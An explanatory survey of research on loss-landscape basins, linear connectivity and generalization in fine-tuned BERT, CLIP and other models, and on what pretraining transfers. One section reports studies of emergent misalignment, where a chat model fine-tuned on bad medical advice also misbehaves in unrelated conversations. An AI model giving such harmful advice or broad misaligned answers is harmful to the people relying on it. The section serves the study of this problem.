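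In reply, Juneja and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same cluster with pairs from different clusters. If distance alone determined the gap, distance and the gap would have the same relationship in both kinds of pair. Instead, distance rose faster with the gap within clusters than between them. This argues against the simplest version of the distance account, though they found no sharp division between the two kinds of pair. They also accept that the basins might matter only indirectly, by forcing models apart, and that distance might be more closely tied to the rule a model follows. Kwok and colleagues found on QNLI that distance and barriers do not always correspond in BERT.

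Another possibility is that models in the smaller clusters are worse in general. Juneja and colleagues point out that even the best of the 12 MNLI models in the smaller cluster is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on lexical overlap examples, compared with 1.0 on ordinary examples. But the two clusters' averages differ more on ordinary examples (2.5 standard deviations) than on lexical overlap examples (1.9). A model's position between the clusters also correlated slightly more with ordinary MNLI accuracy (0.74) than with lexical overlap accuracy (0.67).

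The paper's better argument comes from the constituent heuristic. Models that resist it tend to be less accurate on ordinary MNLI examples, so the clusters can't simply be good models and bad ones. The CoLA outlier is consistent with this, since it was average on ordinary examples and the best on unusual ones.

For QQP the objection is harder to answer. Position between the clusters correlated more strongly with ordinary F1 (0.86) than with PAWS-QQP (0.64). Juneja and colleagues concede that these clusters may not differ mainly in sensitivity to word order. They also caution that they measured both the gaps and ordinary performance on the same held-out data, which could make the two look more closely related than they are.

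Reordered neurons are an unlikely explanation for the separate basins. When the researchers applied the matching methods from *Git Re-Basin* within each of BERT's attention heads (the units that relate words to one another), the best match left every neuron where it was. The methods may still have missed some reorderings.

### Other pretrained models

RoBERTa has the same design as BERT, but its developers pretrained it for longer and with somewhat different settings. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa models on MNLI and found no clear clusters. These models were also far better than the BERT models on the lexical overlap examples, scoring roughly 70% to 80%.

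RoBERTa still had barriers about as large as BERT's, but they did not divide the models into groups or follow any obvious difference in behavior. A barrier alone therefore doesn't show that two fine-tuned models use different heuristics. Juneja and colleagues suggest that clear clusters may mean a model would benefit from more pretraining, but RoBERTa differs from BERT in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

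Whether barriers appear also depends on model size. An appendix to the conference version compares four sizes of BERT on MNLI, using models with high, middling and low lexical overlap scores. In BERT-tiny, the smallest, barriers separated the models whatever their scores. In BERT-small, the loss was low near each fine-tuned model but still high in between, as if the basins moved closer together as the models grew. The lines between BERT-large models had no barriers. The split between heuristics in the main experiments may therefore appear only in a middle range of sizes, with smaller models too disconnected to form clusters and larger ones too well connected to form separate ones.

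### Training the output layer first

Juneja and colleagues also nearly removed BERT's clusters by training the new, randomly initialized output layer first, with the other layers frozen, and then fine-tuning the whole network.

The method had been proposed to improve out-of-distribution accuracy. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared three procedures on ten image datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on in-distribution images and 59% on out-of-distribution ones. Training only the output layer gave 83% and 66%. Training the output layer first and then fine-tuning the whole model did best on both, beating ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 point in-distribution and 10 points out-of-distribution.

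Their explanation is that a poor output layer causes training to distort the pretrained representations. In a small example of this effect, a network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its pretrained layer computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and its new output layer multiplies the result by v. The right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, but x₂ is zero in every training example.

- **Training only the output layer** gives v = 2, and the network is right for all inputs.
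- **Training all the weights from v = 0**, in very small steps, raises v and b₁ together until their product is 2. This happens at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. Since x₂ is always zero, b₂ stays at 1. The network now computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is right on the training data and wrong elsewhere.
- **Training the output layer first and then all the weights** leaves the network at v = 2, because its training error is already zero.

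The values in the second case follow from the gradients, which change v² and b₁² at the same rate. The difference b₁² − v² therefore stays at its initial value of 1.

The starting value of v affects the result. When v starts at 1, training all the weights ends with v and b₁ both at about 1.41, and the network computes 2x₁ + 1.41x₂. Two runs that differ only in the output layer's starting value therefore agree on every training example but disagree on unusual inputs.

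Kumar and colleagues found that in real networks, training the output layer first made the representations change 10 to 100 times less afterward. The benefit depends on good pretrained representations. With a weaker pretrained model, or with test images very similar to the training images, ordinary fine-tuning could do better than training the output layer alone.

For BERT, the first stage also removes much of the difference between seeds. Finding the best output layer for a frozen network is a convex problem with no separate basins, so all the runs move toward the same solution and begin full fine-tuning from nearly the same place. Juneja and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the convexity gaps on MNLI and left one slight outlier.

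However, although the procedure nearly eliminated the separate basins, it only slightly changed the models' scores on the lexical overlap examples that had distinguished those basins. If the basins were the main reason that BERT models wrongly rely on word overlap, the scores would probably have improved more.

These results suggest that the random output layer helps send BERT runs into different basins. The CoLA runs offer some further support, because the script started every run with the same output layer and only one of the 48 models split off. Juneja and colleagues are cautious about this evidence, since a single outlier could easily be due to chance.

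### Replications and related tests

Several later experiments repeat parts of this work, but none combines many seeds, clustering and a test for heuristics on a modern language model.

Thaman's student project, *Effects of Pre-training and Fine-tuning Time on the Linear Connectivity*, measured convexity gaps for BERT and two sizes of RoBERTa on MNLI and QQP, with two seeds per model, but did not test for heuristics. Thaman reports that the gaps shrank as fine-tuning went on, but the numbers are unreliable. The project also defines an "improved" gap as the largest convexity gap on any stretch of the line. This must equal the ordinary gap, which already covers every stretch, yet the reported changes in the two differ for every model and task.

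In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, R and P (2026) found little sign of separate basins in a newer relative of BERT. They fine-tuned four copies of a multiple-choice model built on ModernBERT-large, varying only the seed. Along the line between two of them, accuracy dipped by 0.7 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.1 to 1.5. The midpoints of all six pairs were on average slightly more accurate than the copies, but two copies typically gave different answers to 9.5% of the test questions. This is not a close replication, because the starting checkpoint already had a trained output layer, which in BERT nearly removes the clusters. Khan and colleagues also did not sort the copies by the rules they follow.

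*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) has the widest test of recent models. It trained versions of 18 models with different seeds to follow five kinds of rule, such as a cipher, and measured how well networks on the line between two versions followed the same rule. The worst network on each line typically kept 98% of what training had added. Another test compared two ways of teaching a model to answer in French, German or Spanish, either by training it on correct answers or by training it to imitate a model with instructions in its prompt. Networks on all 33 lines between versions trained in these two ways kept at least 86% of the gain.

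However, these networks had learned the same intended rule, and the test measured only how well they followed it. If two versions had learned rules that differ only on unusual inputs, the scores would not show it. The BERT experiment, by contrast, depended on training data that fit more than one rule.

Juneja and colleagues suggested looking for basins of image classifiers that differ in whether they rely on a spurious cue. They thought such splits might be rarer for images than for text, because image classifiers can combine local textures and curves, while grammar ties together a whole sentence. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) asked more generally whether networks that rely on different mechanisms are connected. They count two networks as similar in mechanism if the same changes to an input leave both networks' outputs unaffected. They conclude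 that two networks that are not linearly connected have different mechanisms.

That conclusion agrees with the BERT clusters, but it can hold only after accounting for reordered neurons, which can create a barrier on their own. RoBERTa may also pose a difficulty. Its barriers might reflect differences in mechanism that HANS does not measure, or they might not affect how the models generalize, and existing tests can't distinguish between these possibilities.

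## Do models in one basin always generalize alike?

Networks in one basin can generalize very differently. The clearest evidence is that two networks on the line between the image model CLIP and a version fine-tuned on ImageNet have the same accuracy on ImageNet but differ by almost nine percentage points on unusual images. The BERT clusters suggested that models in different basins follow different rules, but did not show that models in the same basin share a rule.

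### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Evidence for the claim that two models with a barrier between them generalize differently comes from pairs that have a barrier, so it doesn't show whether two models without one generalize alike. Similarly, people who live in different countries have different addresses, but so do most people who live in the same country.

A simple model of the two apple shoppers shows that the claim about models without a barrier can fail completely. Suppose a model rates an apple's ripeness as

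score = a × color + b × smell,

where color is 1 for red and 0 for green, and smell is 1 for a ripe smell and 0 otherwise. In the shop the two cues always agree, so any weights with a + b = 1 are perfect. The weights (1, 0) use color alone and (0, 1) use smell alone. Every model on the line between them is also perfect in the shop, so there is no barrier. But a ripe apple that stays green scores 0 with the color model, 1 with the smell model and 0.5 with their midpoint.

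Lubana and colleagues conjecture that models rely on different mechanisms if they are not linearly connected. The conjecture doesn't cover linearly connected models, but they say these may also rely on different mechanisms, and suggest that this requires the mechanisms to be similarly complex.

In their own experiments, connected models did behave alike. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 pictures with a small added box whose position indicated the class, and the classifiers came to rely on it. They then fine-tuned these classifiers on pictures without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned model usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. At a large rate, a barrier appeared between the two models, and they responded differently when the box moved.

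Fine-tuned models could still rely heavily on the box. In one test, 60% of the original training pictures had boxes, and fine-tuning used 2,500 pictures without them. The fine-tuned model scored 75.7% on pictures without boxes but only 23.6% when the boxes were in random positions. Lubana and colleagues raised the score with random boxes to 73.4% using a fine-tuning method that creates a barrier between the new model and the old one. The method also trains the model to represent pictures with and without boxes similarly, and neither part worked well alone.

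### From CLIP to its fine-tuned version

CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning. It compares an image with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the best match. Because the checkpoint and the fine-tuned model both work as classifiers, researchers can measure accuracy along the whole line between them.

In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and then mixed the original and fine-tuned weights, a method they call WiSE-FT. They tested the mixtures on ImageNet and on five sets of less familiar images, including sketches, artworks, objects in varied scenes and ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 gets wrong. The table shows results for their main CLIP model.

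| Share of fine-tuned weights | ImageNet | Average of the five other test sets | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original CLIP) | 76.6% | 73.3% | 77.6% |
| 0.2 | 83.2% | 76.7% | 80.8% |
| 0.4 | 86.2% | 77.3% | 80.7% |
| 0.6 | 87.1% | 76.0% | 78.2% |
| 0.8 | 86.9% | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2% | 68.6% | 65.4% |

There was no accuracy barrier on any of the six test sets, since every mixture scored at least the weighted average of the two endpoint networks' accuracies. The network with 40% fine-tuned weights and the fully fine-tuned one both scored 86.2% on ImageNet, and every mixture tested between them scored at least as high. Yet the two networks' averages on the other test sets differed by 8.7 points, and their ImageNet-A scores differed by 15.3. Similarly, two networks from a smaller CLIP model differed by 0.1 points on ImageNet but by 9.5 points on the other test sets.

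The effect also appears outside ImageNet. On six further pairs of ordinary and unusual test sets, an equal mixture beat the fully fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 points on the unusual images and lost at most 0.3 points on the ordinary ones. The largest gain was on a test of whether a classifier's answers stay correct across neighboring video frames.

The case where fine-tuning changes only the output layer helps explain why mixtures do well. In that case, averaging the weights gives exactly the same result as averaging the two models' outputs, so the more confident model tends to determine the answer. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original CLIP was more confident on most of the unusual test sets and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so each tended to determine the answer where it was better. When fine-tuning changes every layer, the equivalence is no longer exact. Wortsman and colleagues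 leave open how error on ordinary images is related to error on unusual ones along the line between the two models.

### What about separate training runs?

The network with 40% fine-tuned weights came from averaging, not from its own training run. The CLIP result therefore does not rule out the narrower claim that training runs that end in the same basin generalize alike.

Wortsman and colleagues also compared separate runs. Models trained for the same time at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on the unusual images. This does not settle whether models in one basin generalize alike, because the researchers did not test whether these models were linearly connected. The later model soup experiments showed a barrier between two models whose learning rates also differed by a factor of ten.

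The BERT models are better evidence against the narrower claim. In the larger of the two clusters that Juneja and colleagues found, accuracy on the lexical overlap examples had a standard deviation of 11 points, compared with 12 points across all 100 models. So knowing that two runs ended in the larger basin barely helps predict how similarly they handle word order.

### When mixing with CLIP fails

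Some fine-tuned versions of CLIP mix better with the original than others. Abdollahpourrostam, Sanyal and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Unveiling CLIP Dynamics*, report that mixing improved out-of-distribution accuracy more when there was no barrier on the line between the two models. Smaller learning rates and fine-tuning without data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) also led to lower out-of-distribution error.

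The barrier's apparent usefulness as a predictor of generalization depends on which data it is measured on. A follow-up paper, *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024), used out-of-distribution images to measure both the barrier and the benefit of mixing. If the loss on ImageNet-A rises along a line, accuracy on the same images will probably fall there too, so a correlation between the two is almost inevitable and does not show that a barrier on ordinary images predicts performance on unusual ones.

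The follow-up also uses a looser test for a barrier. It compares the highest loss on the line with the loss of the original CLIP, instead of the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. If fine-tuning makes the model worse on ImageNet-A, a steady rise in loss from one end to the other can count as a barrier.

The study compared nine versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. For some, a mixture did much better on ImageNet-A than the original CLIP, while for others no mixture beat it. The models in flatter regions consistently did worse on ImageNet-A. In two of the failing models, setting a random half of the weights in certain layers to zero before mixing prevented the collapse in accuracy. This suggests that a few layers can cause much of the problem, but two models are too few to show how common that is.

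### Does a basin correspond to an algorithm?

AI safety researchers debated in online posts in 2023 whether the shape of the loss landscape reveals which rule a network has learned. One participant predicted that fine-tuning runs of the largest language models would learn different mechanisms, as BERT's had. The argument was as follows:

1. A pretrained model offers many features that could help with a new task, and different combinations of them work equally well on ordinary data.
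2. With enough pretraining, one combination stands out as the most useful, so every fine-tuning run adopts it.
3. RoBERTa and T5 had trained for much longer than BERT, and their fine-tuned versions were easier to connect or average.
4. Developers usually train large language models on their data only once, and stop well before the loss levels off. They should therefore behave more like BERT.

If the argument is right, longer pretraining should make fine-tuning more consistent, and smaller models trained on more text, such as LLaMA, should fine-tune more consistently than larger ones trained on less, such as GPT-3.

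Later tests of the effect of longer pretraining gave mixed results. Kwok and colleagues found instability in BERT and OLMo, which contradicts the prediction as a general rule, while the averaging results in *Diffract* fit it better. Neither study compared LLaMA with GPT-3 or tested whether separate runs had learned different rules.

The argument also relies on both claims that this section separates. The warning about large models depends on disconnected runs using different mechanisms, and the reassurance about thoroughly pretrained models depends on connected runs using the same one. The CLIP result contradicts the second claim, so even if longer pretraining put all runs in one basin, they could still generalize differently.

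Another participant argued that visible basins need not correspond to distinct algorithms. The main evidence was grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, begins to get new ones right. Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small network trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock) and found that the parts that carry out the general method had been developing almost from the start. The sudden improvement therefore need not mean that the network moved from a memorizing basin to a generalizing one.

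For most of training, then, the network contained two algorithms, and its answers came mostly from memorization. Loss depends only on a network's outputs, so an algorithm that still has little effect on the outputs also has little effect on the loss. On this view, the shape of the loss landscape reflects whichever algorithm currently dominates and can hide another that is still forming.

One reply cited work by Juneja, Lubana and their colleagues as evidence that models share a basin exactly when they generalize alike. A later comment corrected this, since the evidence covers only straight lines between models. Lubana and colleagues had easily found simple curved paths of low loss between a model that relied on the box and one that did not. If a basin includes everything such paths can reach, it can contain models that use different algorithms.

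Others in the debate defined a basin as a set of networks that all run the same algorithm. Networks in a basin then share a rule by definition, but researchers can no longer identify a basin by measuring loss.

The grokking example concerns what the network contained at each moment, not the loss on a straight line between two saved versions, so it does not show that two algorithms can share a basin in that sense. The CLIP mixtures are stronger evidence that they can, though they show a difference in behavior and don't identify the algorithms behind it.

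### Narrow and general misbehavior

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow domain, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It resembles the case of BERT and word overlap because the training data fit at least two rules, "give bad medical advice" and "behave badly in general".

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice from other domains did not produce a model that learned to give bad advice only in medicine. The misbehavior still spread when only a sixth of the examples were bad, and with fewer bad examples the model learned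 neither the medical misbehavior nor the general one well.

To force the model to learn the narrow rule, they minimized

loss on bad medical advice + β × divergence from the original model in other domains.

The divergence measures how much fine-tuning changed the probabilities the model gives to its answers, and β sets how strongly training penalizes such changes. With a high enough β, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

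A lower β could produce a model that seemed narrow because it gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but that showed the broad misbehavior when the researchers scaled up the change in its weights. Training had moved the model toward the general rule, but not far enough to affect its answers. The comparisons below use models that stayed narrow even after this scaling.

Turner and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions for three kinds of small addition to the model. One was a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to one layer's activations, and the other two were adapters of different sizes.

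- **Loss and size.** The general solution reached a lower loss on the medical training data, and did so with a smaller change to the model. The narrow solution usually needed a larger change to do its best, and even then its loss was higher.
- **Robustness to noise.** When the researchers replaced part of each solution with random noise, the narrow one got worse faster.
- **Further training.** When they removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model returned to general misbehavior.

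The general rule fits the medical data better than the rule about medicine does. In the discussion of the results, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow rule does worse because it has to recognize which questions are medical, but the experiments did not test this directly. Suppose the general rule always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.11 nats. If the narrow rule does the same on 95% of the questions but misclassifies the rest as nonmedical and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.01 on those, its average loss is about 0.33 nats, three times as high.

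The return to general misbehavior suggests that the narrow solution does not lie in a separate basin that traps it, at least on the medical loss. The solution was stable only because the penalty changed the loss landscape. In BERT, by contrast, models near the center of the worse cluster stayed there as training continued.

This still doesn't show whether a straight line between the two solutions has a barrier, because training can follow a curve. The 2025 comparison did not measure this. When a reader asked whether a low-loss tunnel joined the solutions, the researchers replied that they might soon have plots of one. If the line has no barrier, the two solutions would be another example of models in one basin that behave very differently on unfamiliar questions.

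The two rules can also coexist in one model. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that, in a model with nine adapters, some adapters produced misbehavior specific to the training topic while the others produced general misbehavior.

In *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interpolated between misaligned models trained on different narrow datasets. The mixtures remained coherent and broadly misaligned. But the models at both ends of each line were already broadly misaligned, so the experiment does not test the line from a narrow solution to a general one.

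Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for other solutions by training one model on one narrow dataset with 29 learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. None produced a model that behaved better in general while fitting the narrow data equally well. The researchers acknowledge that they may not have reached a different minimum. In Sadrtdinov and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, only the most aggressive learning-rate cycles left the basin.

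## Does pretraining pass on features or low-level statistics?

Pretraining mainly passes on learned features when the new task resembles the original one or has few training examples. But some of its benefit, especially faster training, remains even when those features should be useless. Neyshabur and colleagues attributed this remaining benefit to low-level statistics of the data. Other experiments suggest that it also comes from pretrained weights having magnitudes well suited to further training and, in language models, from general procedures such as copying learned during pretraining.

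### What each hypothesis predicts

Feature reuse means that a fine-tuned network benefits from detectors and representations it already has. For example, a network that can detect fur and wheels needs fewer labeled photographs to learn to recognize cats and cars. Low-level statistics are properties of the data that remain after its structure is destroyed. In an image, they include how often each pixel value occurs but not where it occurs.

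Scrambling the images of the new task can help separate feature reuse from the effect of low-level statistics. If pretraining helps through feature reuse, its advantage over random starting weights should shrink as the scrambling gets finer, and disappear once no shapes are left. If it helps through low-level statistics, the advantage should remain, because scrambling moves the pixels without changing their values.

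### Shuffling the blocks of an image

Neyshabur and colleagues ran this test on DomainNet's photographs, clip art and sketches. They divided each 224×224-pixel image into equal square blocks and shuffled the blocks at random, using smaller and smaller blocks down to single pixels. Shuffling single pixels still left each pixel's color intact, so in a final version they moved the red, green and blue values separately and let them switch channels.

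At each block size, they compared networks that started from ImageNet weights with networks that started from random ones. Their measure of the benefit was

relative gap = 100 × (pretrained accuracy − scratch accuracy) / pretrained accuracy.

On unshuffled clip art, for example, a pretrained network reached 74.3% accuracy in ordinary training runs, while a network trained from scratch reached 57.9%, which is 22% lower in relative terms.

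Both kinds of network became less accurate as the blocks shrank. The relative gap in accuracy between them also shrank on photographs and clip art, as feature reuse predicts, but not on sketches, which look least like ImageNet photographs.

Neyshabur and colleagues measured training speed as the average accuracy on the training images over 100 passes through the data. Pretrained networks learned at about the same speed at every block size, while networks trained from scratch slowed drastically as the blocks shrank. Pretraining's speed advantage therefore grew as its features became less useful. The researchers conclude that feature reuse is very important, especially for images similar to those used in pretraining, but that low-level statistics also bring large benefits, mostly in speed.

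### Other explanations for the shuffling result

The result for sketches depends partly on measuring the gap in relative terms. A relative gap can stay steady even when the benefit of pretraining has almost disappeared. If shuffling lowered a pretrained network's accuracy from 70% to 7% and a scratch-trained one's from 56% to 5.6%, the relative gap would stay at 20%, but the absolute gap would shrink from 14 points to 1.4.

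The sketches are thin dark lines on a white background, so their pixel values are distributed very differently from those of photographs. If pretraining still helps on shuffled sketches, the reason is probably not that the network has already adapted to similar pixel values.

Some learned features remain useful after pixels are shuffled. For example, a detector that responds to the average color of a patch works almost as well afterward, as long as the color channels are not mixed too.

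The most important alternative is that the benefit comes from the scale of the pretrained weights and not from anything they encode about images. The researchers changed the images but always transferred the weights whole, so this remains possible. Scale matters because each layer multiplies the signal it receives. In a plain network of 50 layers, shrinking the signal by 10% at every layer leaves only about 0.5% of it, while enlarging it by 10% makes it about 117 times as large, and either makes training difficult.

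Batch normalization would have reduced this problem, but the researchers left it out. They instead used Fixup, which scales the random starting weights so that networks without batch normalization can still train. The networks trained from scratch therefore started at a reasonable scale, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of the remaining speed gap was due to scale.

### Keeping only the scale of the weights

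Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested scale directly in *Transfusion*. For each layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, they drew new random weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the pretrained weights. The new network has the scale of the pretrained one but none of its features.

They trained networks to identify eye photographs that showed diabetic damage serious enough to need a specialist. The table gives the AUC for ResNet-50, which is the chance that the network rates a randomly chosen photograph with such damage above a randomly chosen one without it.

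| Training images | Random start | Scale only | Full pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2% | – | 94.6% |
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| About 250,000 | 96.4% | – | 96.7% |

With 10,000 images, scale alone recovered 1.1 of the 1.5 points that pretraining added, or 73%. With more images, pretraining added too little for the differences to be assigned to one cause. The researchers used standard training settings without tuning them for each model, which may have put the random start at a disadvantage.

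The scale of the weights had a clearer effect on training speed. ResNet-50 learned faster from the rescaled random weights than from ordinary ones, both on the eye photographs and on four of the five conditions in CheXpert's chest X-rays. The effect was weaker in smaller networks. Shuffling the pretrained weights, which preserves their exact distribution, gave about the same speed as drawing new ones from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. The distribution's effect on speed therefore seems to come mostly from its mean and variance.

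Features also helped, but they did not have to come from photographs. Raghu and colleagues filled the first layer with Gabor filters, which are striped patterns calculated from a formula, and left the other layers random. This sped up training as much as using the pretrained first layer.

### Five kinds of medical image

Both studies used convolutional networks, which have detectors that slide across the image, and their medical datasets were mostly large. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) repeated the scale test on five medical datasets with four network designs, training each combination five times. The table compares ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. Scoring differs between datasets, but higher is always better.

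| Dataset and number of images | ResNet-50: random | Scale only | Pretrained | DeiT-S: random | Scale only | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs, 3,662 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
| Mammograms, 10,239 | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.907 | 0.895 | 0.949 |
| Skin lesions, 25,331 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
| Chest X-rays, 224,316 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |
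| Lymph node tissue, 327,680 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 |

Scale alone recovered 92% of ResNet-50's gain from pretraining on lymph node tissue, but only 37% on mammograms and 7% on eye photographs. On the other two datasets, it did slightly worse than an ordinary random start. For DeiT-S, scale never recovered more than 18% of the gain. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images, so they have more to learn from data, and they learn much of it during pretraining.

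Matsoukas et al. conclude that when pretraining helps a lot, most of the benefit comes from feature reuse. They describe the earlier findings of Raghu et al. and Neyshabur et al. as an isolated case, in which a convolutional network learns from a large dataset that looks little like ImageNet. They say the small gains in that case come largely from weight statistics.

Their results support the last point in only one of four comparisons, ResNet-50 on lymph node tissue. On chest X-rays, the scale-only versions of both convolutional networks scored below the random start, and on tissue the other convolutional network, Inception-v3, gained nothing from the scale-only start. The two largest datasets are also the two least like ImageNet, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of dissimilarity. The results on eye photographs in *Transfusion* suggest that size matters by itself,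 since the advantage of pretraining shrank from 2.4 points to 0.1 as the training set grew from 5,000 images to 100,000.

Matsoukas and colleagues also found that training became steadily faster as they replaced the scale-only weights with the actual pretrained ones in more layers, so speed depends on more than scale. At least for unshuffled images, this counts against the conclusion from the shuffled images that the speed benefit is independent of feature reuse.

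Neither study measured barriers. Two networks that start from separate scale-only draws don't inherit the same neurons in the same order, so there is little reason to expect them to share a basin, even if both train well. For a more direct test, Neyshabur and colleagues proposed that future work keep only the strongest directions of each layer's weights and check whether fine-tuned networks still end in the same basin.

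### Pretraining on nonsense

In language, researchers can run a different test by removing the content from the pretraining data and keeping its structure. For *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) invented a vocabulary of 5,000 three-letter strings and built documents by picking words at random. They created 100,000 pairs of documents and "summaries" by applying simple operations, such as copying the first sentence or every sentence that contains a keyword.

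They pretrained a small T5 model on these pairs and fine-tuned it on four real summarization tasks. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words a summary shares with one written by a person.

| Task | Random start | Nonsense text | Wikipedia text, same operations | Standard T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 9.9 | 35.2 | 34.1 | 39.4 |
| Basketball reports | 4.0 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 37.5 |
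| XSum news | 15.5 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 29.2 |
| Film reviews | 10.2 | 15.7 | 19.2 | 24.7 |

Pretraining on nonsense text recovered an average of 95% of the standard model's advantage on the first two tasks and 37% on the last two, where the summaries are shorter. Replacing the nonsense with Wikipedia text, while keeping the same operations, added at most 3.5 points. Real text helped more with an older set of pretraining tasks, which included putting shuffled sentences back in order. With those tasks, it added almost 8 points on both basketball reports and film reviews.

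Krishna and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit comes from a better starting point for training, not from transfer of knowledge. For news, their controls point more specifically to practice in copying. Pretraining on reordering nonsense sentences raised the CNN/Daily Mail score to 28.6, but when the model had to output only the correct order, without copying the sentences, the score was 7.2, below the random start. A task of filling in missing words showed the same contrast, with a score of 34.5 when the model copied out the whole document and 10.2 when it produced only the missing words.

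The model therefore seems to learn how to copy, a reusable procedure even though it involves no knowledge of language. Results from pointer-generator networks, an older design with a built-in mechanism for copying words from the input, support this. They scored 29.7 on the same news task without pretraining, and pretraining on nonsense barely changed their score.

Copying does not explain all of the benefit, however. In one pretraining task, the model had to produce the second half of a nonsense document from the first half, which gave no information about the second because the words were random. Pretraining on this task did not help with news, but it raised the score on basketball reports from 4.0 to 33.7. The model may have learned to write long texts made of sentences, or its weights may have reached a better scale. The experiment did not distinguish between these possibilities.

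### Dividing up the benefit

Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, tried to measure how much each ingredient contributes. They fine-tuned a small T5 on six tasks, including summarization, reading comprehension and predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction. For each starting point they calculated

share of benefit = (score − random-start score) / (standard T5 score − random-start score),

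and averaged it over the six tasks.

| Starting point | Share of standard T5's benefit |
|---|---|
| 10,000 steps of training on Wikipedia | 77% |
| LIME, three kinds of symbol-substitution puzzle | 67% |
| Set, repeating a sequence without its duplicates | 65% |
| Dyck, filling gaps in strings of matching brackets | 49% |
| Identity, copying a sequence | 46% |
| Random weights with the means and spreads of the Set model's | 39% |
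| Random weights with one normalization setting lowered | 21% |

The last row changes one number, which controls the size of the signals entering each attention layer. The row above it matches the scale of every set of weights, as Raghu and colleagues did with images.

On this accounting, well-scaled weights provide 39% of the benefit of ordinary pretraining. The Set model's exact weights provide another 26 percentage points, which can be attributed to reusable structure. The remaining 35 points partly reflect longer training, since the standard T5 had trained for 524,000 steps. When both were pretrained for 10,000 steps, the Wikipedia model beat the Set model by only 12 points. The other 23 points required much longer training on natural text.

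These shares are rough. On two of the six tasks, ordinary pretraining improved the score by less than 5 points, yet those tasks count as much in the average as reading comprehension, where it added 60 points. The share credited to scale also depends on how well the random start was scaled, since a better default would raise the random-start score and leave less for pretraining to fix. Wu and colleagues add that a better choice of statistics might recover more than 39%, so the 26 points are not firm evidence of structure.

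Individual tasks provide stronger evidence. On reading comprehension, Set recovered about 52% of the benefit and Identity only 15%. Both models trained on equally meaningless sequences, but removing duplicates, unlike copying, requires keeping track of which symbols have already appeared.

### Shuffling the weights of procedural models

More recent work calls such sequences procedural data, meaning the output of simple algorithms. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, reports that different algorithms improve different skills. On multiplication, a model pretrained on well-chosen procedural data beat one pretrained on web text.

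Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues ran two controls on very small transformers in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026). In the first, they shuffled the symbols within each pretraining sequence. This destroyed the structure of the pretraining data, whereas the 2020 image experiment destroyed the structure of the new task's data. Both preserved low-level statistics. After shuffling, the benefit of pretraining disappeared on most tasks. When the task was to look up one of 30 stored values, for example, accuracy reached up to 98.9% after pretraining on intact sequences, but was 10.3% after pretraining on shuffled ones and 11.3% from a random start.

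Before fine-tuning, the second control shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, which preserves their scale. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs with the best kind of procedural data for each task.

| Task | Random start | Shuffled weights | Intact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a stored value | 11.3% | 17.2% | 98.9% |
| Addition | 59.1% | 61.0% | 87.8% |
| Addition with the digits reversed | 76.4% | 82.9% | 90.1% |
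| Sorting numbers | 82.7% | 94.2% | 98.7% |

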